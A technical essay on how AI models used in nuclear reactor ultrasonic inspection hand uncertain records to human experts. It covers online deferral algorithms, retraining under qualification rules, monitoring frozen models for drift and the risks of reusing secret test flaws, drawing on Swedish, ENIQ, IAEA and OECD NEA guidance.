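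According to the overview *SNAD* (2026), astronomers still use active anomaly discovery, alongside a newer method called PineForest. *Supernova scores for active anomaly detection* (2026) explains that PineForest keeps adding random trees to an isolation forest and discards those that fit the expert's answers worst. As few as ten known examples can speed up the search considerably. The expert may also answer "unknown", which removes the object from the data. That may suit astronomy, but Sandia's engineering review is a better model for inspections, where the records that an expert can't explain are among the most important to keep.

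### Harmless patterns are quick to learn

*Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) describes a system that sends astronomers unusual alerts from a sky survey. By January 2026, 31 volunteers had given it about 1,500 thumbs-up or thumbs-down reactions. They all rejected eclipsing binaries, a harmless class made up of pairs of stars that regularly block each other's light. After retraining, most of these dropped out of the top of the ranking, which is the clearest result from real users. Most other classes received conflicting answers. Dwarf novae, for example, were the largest class among both the accepted and the rejected alerts.

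Even Ishida and colleagues' model improved only by learning what to ignore, because it changed only when the expert called a candidate ordinary. Inspections also provide far more examples of what to ignore than of rare failures. If one harmless condition causes 10% of the handed-over records, a single inspection provides 300 labelled examples of it. With 20 failures per inspection, a kind of failure that makes up 0.5% of all failures occurs about once in ten inspections. If the model hands over only one in five of these unfamiliar failures, the expert will wait about 50 inspections, on average, to see the first.

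A system needs far more answers to show that a harmless pattern is safe to clear than it needs to learn the pattern. After 300 harmless answers and no failures, the failure rate among such records could still be as high as 1%, nearly ten times the threshold for a review. Bringing that upper limit below the threshold would take about 2,850 harmless answers in a row, or nearly ten inspections. EPRI's team, which retrained its model on site with three old files to remove a common false alarm, had to rely on other evidence. A physical explanation of the harmless echo is one good form of evidence. Another is a test that inserts virtual flaws into records with the harmless pattern and checks that the retrained model still hands those records to an expert.

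### When experts answer late

Online deferral learns the deferral rule itself while the system is running. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) studies a language model whose uncertain answers go into a queue for experts. The system learns whether an answer was right only after it has handed over the question and an expert has reached it.

Each answer comes with one of $K$ confidence levels. Let $h_j$ be the model's unknown accuracy at level $j$, $c_e$ the cost of a wrong answer, and $M_t(b)$ the full cost of adding a question to a queue of length $b$ at time $t$, including the delay it causes later. The best policy hands over a question when

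$$c_e(1-h_j)>M_t(b)$$

A longer queue makes each review more expensive, so the system keeps more of the model's doubtful answers.

The obvious approach is to replace $h_j$ with the accuracy observed so far. This can fail permanently. If the first few answers at some level happen to be right, the system stops handing over questions at that level, receives no more labels for it and never discovers its mistake. The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, instead uses a cautious lower bound on the accuracy. When all $N$ checked answers at a level have been right, the bound for a run of $T$ questions is

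$$\underline h_j=(T\ln T)^{-1/N}$$

The bound is low when there are few labels, so the system keeps asking. Saketos and colleagues prove that, for $K$ levels, the algorithm's regret (its extra loss compared with a policy that knows every $h_j$ from the start) grows no faster than about $\sqrt{KT}$. The regret grows only logarithmically with $T$ if every level's accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold for deferral. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

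They tested it on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, and used agreement among 20 generated answers as the confidence level. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The figures below are the average regret over 100 runs of 100,000 questions with Qwen3-4B, the larger of their two main models.

| Method | GSM8K (mathematics) | NuminaMath (mathematics) | MedMCQA (medicine) |
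|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD with a less cautious bound | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Observed accuracy, no caution | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Stated confidence taken as accuracy, no learning | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Cautious learning that ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Without learning, the system did well where the stated confidence was informative and badly on the medical questions, where that confidence was almost meaningless. The averages for the method without caution don't show how much its runs varied. With a smaller model on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, and the runs that deferred less did worse. An operator could not have recognised a bad run from its labels, because the errors were in the answers that nobody checked.

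The remedy requires many more expert reviews when failures are rare. With the costs in these experiments and no queue, KL-PBD needs 49 correct answers in a row at a confidence level before it stops handing over questions at that level to experts. In the running example, where a missed failure costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the same formula requires about 13,950 harmless records in a row for each level, which is more than four inspections' worth of reviews. The caution is justified, but a plant would need evidence from elsewhere, such as mock-ups or other plants, to avoid having experts read almost every record at the start.

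The paper also assumes that experts are always right. An expert who dismissed a real failure would supply false evidence that the model can safely clear such records, and the cautious bound does not account for this. The queue raises another safety concern. In one set of runs, increasing the penalty for waiting a hundredfold cut the deferral rate from 50% to 23%, lowered accuracy from 91% to 81%, and more than halved the number of labels. A plant would do better to let the recordings wait, as it would when an expert is tired.

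### Correcting an expert's answers

An expert who is wrong in a predictable way can still be useful. If an analyst always reports cracks as 1 mm too deep, the system can subtract 1 mm. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, also from October 2026, combine this idea with online deferral. The system has its own prediction $h$ and may pay for an expert's answer $M$. It then predicts

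$$\hat Y=M+\Delta(M-h)$$

where $\Delta$ is a correction that depends on how far the expert and the model disagree. The system must choose both the expert and the correction function before it sees the answer.

The system's early corrections to experts' answers are poor, which can make a good expert look bad. If the system then stops asking that expert, it gets no more answers to improve the correction with. The proposed algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, fits one correction to each expert's own history and another to the answers of all experts, and gives more weight to whichever has worked better for that expert. It also limits the influence of observations made under high uncertainty, and favours experts whose corrected answers might still prove valuable. Under assumptions about how errors depend on the known features of a case, its total extra loss over $T$ rounds, compared with an ideal system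 that knows the best expert and correction for each case in advance, grows roughly as $\sqrt T\log T$.

The tests used one synthetic data stream and three streams of weather data. Costs, including fees, were about 2% to 7% lower than with the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. When the fee on one stream rose fiftyfold, the share of cases sent to an expert fell from 96% to 0.1%, as it should. But the experts were simulated sensors and trained models, whose errors may be more regular than a person's.

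The method also receives the true outcome after every round, whether or not the case was sent to an expert. That is realistic for forecasting tomorrow's temperature, but a crack dismissed during an inspection is not discovered the next day. In inspection, the corrections would have to come from seeded flaws or confirmed repairs.

The system can do little to correct a yes-or-no answer, since it can only accept or reverse it. A plant could learn more by asking its analysts to rate each record from 1 to 10. If seeded flaws showed that an analyst had become too reluctant to report flaws, the plant could also follow up on records with slightly lower ratings.

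## Can the system be changed after it has been approved?

The experts' answers are useful only if someone changes the system in response, but an approval covers only the version that passed the test. If a plant retrained its model after every inspection, it would soon be relying on a version that nobody had qualified. Inspection guidance mostly avoids this by requiring a frozen model, whose parameters don't change after approval. An EPRI engineer told EPRI Journal that "qualification would be impossible" if the model kept evolving in the field.

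That is right for a model that updates itself during an inspection. It is less convincing for scheduled updates, where engineers stop the training and test the new version before installing it. Such updates are possible but expensive, because each test needs examples of flaws, which are scarce.

Freezing the model also helps engineers investigate a miss. A frozen model always gives the same output for the same data, so an engineer who finds a missed crack can rerun the old recording and see what score the crack received. If the model changed every week, the plant would have to keep every version to do this.

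### A frozen model in a changing plant

A frozen model can still become less accurate because its input data change. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a September 2025 technical report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists ageing and reconfiguration of the plant among the causes. It also gives the example of a model that sorts condition reports and becomes less accurate as new staff with different writing styles replace the old. In ultrasonic inspection, a change of settings alone can reduce accuracy, as the Oak Ridge experiments showed when the researchers skipped the correction for amplification.

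ENIQ recommends watching the false-call rate as an early warning. A decline in performance should show up there first, because inspections have far more chances for a false call than for a miss. In the running example, an operator would notice if the number of handed-over records rose from 3,000 to 3,500. But if the model's miss rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the model would clear one more failure without anyone knowing.

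This warning works only if the change makes sound metal look suspicious. A worn probe that weakens every echo could instead lower all the scores, reducing both false calls and detections, and the model would seem to have improved. Operators should investigate falls in the rate as well as rises. They could also scan the same test piece before each inspection and check that its known flaws still get the same scores.

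### Moving the threshold

The smallest change is to keep the model and move the deferral threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the expert still sees every record they would have seen before, along with some new ones. The model's miss rate therefore can't rise, but the expert's might, because they have more records to read and a smaller share of those records contain failures. Raising the threshold is riskier because the system then clears records that an expert used to see.

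The Swedish process does not seem to treat more cautious and less cautious changes differently. *Qualification Process* (Hjern, 2022) describes how the Swedish Qualification Centre, which approved the Ringhals inspection, handles changes. After a minor change, the laboratory repeats the applicable parts of the original test. This requalification is allowed only if the conditions that influence the result stay largely the same. Larger changes, such as a change in the evaluation criteria, require a new qualification. A deferral threshold looks like such a criterion, so even a more cautious threshold might require a new qualification.

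The deferral threshold can change even when the model is frozen. A system that always hands the 3% of records with the highest scores to experts has a different threshold at every inspection. The approval therefore has to cover the deferral rule as well as the model's parameters.

### Retraining, with the old version still in charge

Retraining could count as a minor or a major change under the Swedish process. ENIQ treats the training data as one of the parameters that influence the result, and adding a few files leaves most of the data unchanged. But in EPRI's field trial, retraining with three files more than halved the share of flagged data. It would make more sense to judge a change by the number of records on which the old and new versions disagree.

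A plant can measure the effect of a change by running the new version beside the old one. ENIQ outlines such a scheme, in which the qualified model stays frozen while a second model learns from new inspections. The second model's results don't count until it has passed its own qualification. ENIQ's guidance doesn't cover the details. IAEA recommends a similar arrangement for first introducing a model, and mentions ultrasonic inspection as an area where it has helped.

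Suppose each version hands 3,000 records to the expert, and 2,700 of them are the same. The new version would clear 300 records that the old one hands over, and checking those takes no extra work because the expert already reads them. The new version would also hand over 300 records that the old one clears. Reading those would cost 300 units at the prices used earlier, and might reveal a failure that the approved system missed. That failure could not count as a result of the qualified inspection, but a utility would almost certainly still deal with the crack.

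The comparison still depends on the number of failures. If the new version misses 5% of the failures that the old one finds, the plant needs 59 such failures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Collecting them takes just over three inspections at 19 failures per inspection, or about 30 years at a plant with two failures a year.

### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get certain updates approved in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

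Such a plan would suit inspection in one respect, because a plant could agree on the rules between outages instead of arguing about a change while the reactor is shut down. However, the plan can't be more reliable than the test it prescribes, and a plant may have only 20 failures to test a new version on, while a hospital can often use thousands of patients.

A safer plan for a reactor head would allow only updates that add to the records the approved version already sends to the expert. Even a useless update could not then increase the number of failures that the model clears. An update that added 300 records per inspection would justify the extra reading if it found one more failure about every three inspections. The regulator would mainly have to check that the extra reading did not make the expert less accurate.

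The drawback is that such a system could never learn to ignore anything. Harmless patterns are what a system learns most quickly from experts' answers, and removing them would still require a full qualification.

### When every version takes the same test

Test flaws are expensive. According to the Swedish nuclear power companies' *PBM2 Qualification Scheme for Qualification of NDE Systems in Sweden* (2021), the plant and the qualification body must approve the manufacturer and its production plan, and someone normally has to check each finished test piece. Using the same secret flaws for every version of the model would save money, but it causes two problems.

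The first is that a version can pass by luck. Suppose a model finds 90% of flaws and must find all 29 in the test to pass. Its chance of passing is 4.7%. If the developer submits ten versions that are no better, and each tends to miss different flaws, the chance that at least one passes is 38%. Using new flaws for each attempt would leave that chance at 38%, but a longer test would reduce it. With 51 flaws, each version has about a 0.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is at most 5%.

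The second problem is that each result reveals something about the flaws. How much it reveals depends on what the developer hears. If the answer is only "passed" or "failed", ten rounds of results can lead the developer to submit at most

$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{9}=1023$$

different versions. To keep the chance that any version with a detection rate of 90% or less passes below 5%, even in the worst case, the test needs $n$ flaws, where

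$$1023\times 0.9^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge 95$$

If the flaws are reused, 95 are enough for ten rounds, whereas ten separate tests with 51 fresh flaws each would take 510. The calculation assumes that the flaws are independent and that no other information about them leaks out, but it suggests that reusing flaws is quite safe when the results are kept this brief.

Reusing the same test is much less safe when the developer learns which flaws the model missed. Suppose the first version finds 26 of 29 flaws, which shows a detection rate of at least 75%. The developer trains the next version on flaws just like the three it missed, and it finds all 29. The same calculation now gives a detection rate of at least 90%. But the new version may be no better at finding any other flaw, so the first result is still more trustworthy.

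The Swedish process limits this kind of help. Hjern says that the report on a failed qualification may not suggest corrective measures, because that could undermine the centre's independence. Yet before trying again, the laboratory must show that it has corrected the shortcomings that caused the failure, which it can hardly do without knowing what they were. As a compromise, the centre could describe the kind of flaw that the model missed, then replace the missed flaws with new ones of the same kind.

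The recordings also have to be kept secret, since a developer with a copy could train on them. The Swedish nuclear power companies require routines to stop participants from taking information away in any form, including on computer media. For a model, this probably means running the test on the qualification body's own machines.

A set of test flaws goes out of date even if it stays secret. Qualification tests include flaws that are hard to find, and ENIQ notes that for a learned model these may include types that were rare in its training data. Retraining changes which types are rare, so flaws chosen to challenge the first version may not challenge a later one.

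### Replaying old failures

A regression test runs the new version on cases that an earlier version got right, to check that the update has not broken anything. It takes little effort and needs no new flaws to test on.

In the running example, one inspection yields 18 confirmed failures. If the new version clears one of them, the developer has a clear warning. If it hands over all 18, it could still be missing up to 15% of the failures the old version finds. Ten such inspections would yield 180 failures, and a perfect result on those would lower that limit to 1.7%, provided the failures were separate flaws.

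These figures also assume that the new version did not train on the failures in the test, since otherwise it may simply remember them.

Regression tests cover only flaws that reached an expert or came to light later. If every version of the system clears a flaw and nobody finds it later, it never becomes part of the test. The IAEA similarly warns that validation in general may reveal little about rare events that are absent from the data. Old recordings also come from old equipment, so a new version could pass every replay and still do badly with a newer probe.

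### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Few of the requirements are legally binding. SSMFS 2008:13, the regulation behind the Swedish companies' scheme, requires plants to inspect reactor vessels and other important components with systems "qualified to reliably detect, characterise and size" the defects that can occur in them. An independent body approved by the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority must supervise the qualification. The passage the companies quote does not mention learned models or set a required number of flaws. Those details come from the companies' scheme and the centre's process, which are not law, although a plant has to follow them to get its certificate.

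The remaining documents are advisory. ENIQ's guidance on machine learning dates from 2021, and ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) now includes it in its table of recommended practices. The IAEA notes that its report does not represent a consensus of its member states. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises an exercise in which regulators, operators and developers worked through a hypothetical case involving software that looks for anomalies in live plant data. The findings therefore apply to inspection only indirectly. The NEA released the full report in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

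| Source | Failure data | Human review | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish scheme and process | Generally at least 10 flaws; details of blind flaws stay secret | Analysts take a blind test, valid for five years | Laboratory reports changes; the centre decides whether to test again |
| ENIQ | Representative flaws and sound material; the qualification body controls the final test data | Extent of the test depends on what the human still does | Only frozen versions qualify |
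| IAEA | Test data fully separate from training data | Trials with typical users in realistic conditions | Periodic tests, with a new model if performance has declined too far |
| OECD NEA | Representative, well-managed data | Better training for users | No specific recommendation |

A perfect score on only ten flaws is weak evidence. Inspectors traditionally make up for this by testing the hardest flaws and arguing from physics that the method will find the easier ones too. ENIQ expects such arguments to be less convincing for a learned model and says more evidence may be needed. The Swedish figure of ten is reasonable for methods that engineers can explain physically, but it is hard to defend for a neural network.

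Participants in the OECD NEA exercise wanted AI systems to justify their outputs in a way that others can audit, but agreed that such justifications are not enough where safety is at stake. They would continue to rely on defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. They also recommended work on standards for verifying and validating AI.

The Swedish test for analysts poorly imitates their work behind a screen. The test's sound sections are normally only twice as long in total as its flawed ones, whereas nearly all the data from a reactor head are free of flaws. When the test has ten or more flaws, an analyst must find at least 80% of them to pass, and any missed flaw must be shallower than the largest crack that the plant could safely tolerate. False calls may not exceed 20% of the number of flaws. The weld model that PNNL tested would have failed if that limit had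 applied to the model's own marks, because it made nearly 50 false calls on 40 flaws and the limit would have allowed only eight. The limit therefore makes sense only for the analyst's final report.

The IAEA's recommendation to test software and users together is closer to what a system that defers needs. Sweden offers a similar option, called system qualification, which tests equipment, procedure and personnel as a unit. But replacing any part, even one analyst, requires reassessing the whole unit. Plants therefore have a good reason to prefer separate certificates, under which a retrained model might go into use without anyone testing how analysts perform with it.

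EPRI and ENIQ disagree more directly about models that only double-check human work. EPRI's guide for utilities says that such use needs no qualification. ENIQ considers and rejects that argument because analysts who know what the model found may be influenced by it. It concludes that every use needs qualification. EPRI's position seems reasonable if the analysts finish and record their findings before they see the model's results. Otherwise, ENIQ has the better argument.

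The sources differ less than they seem to on models that keep learning. ENIQ leaves continuous learning out of its guidance, and ASTM (2021) limits its radiography guide to systems whose code and parameters are fixed after qualification. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, also guidance, likewise covers models that are frozen at approval. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), written for ships, states that such systems need continuous monitoring and "dynamic adjustments". According to MeriTalk, nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada have also called for continuous monitoring, while describing the pace of AI development as "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow way of making changes. A plant can monitor a frozen model continuously, and it can also adjust the model if someone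 tests each adjustment before use.

In Sweden, analysts' certificates expire after five years, but the approval of a procedure has no time limit as long as nothing significant changes. A frozen model could therefore remain approved after the certificates of the analysts who work with it have expired. The centre can withdraw the approval if the technique turns out to be unable to detect a type of flaw that it was approved for. With a one-sided screen, the centre would learn this only if someone found a flaw that the model had cleared.
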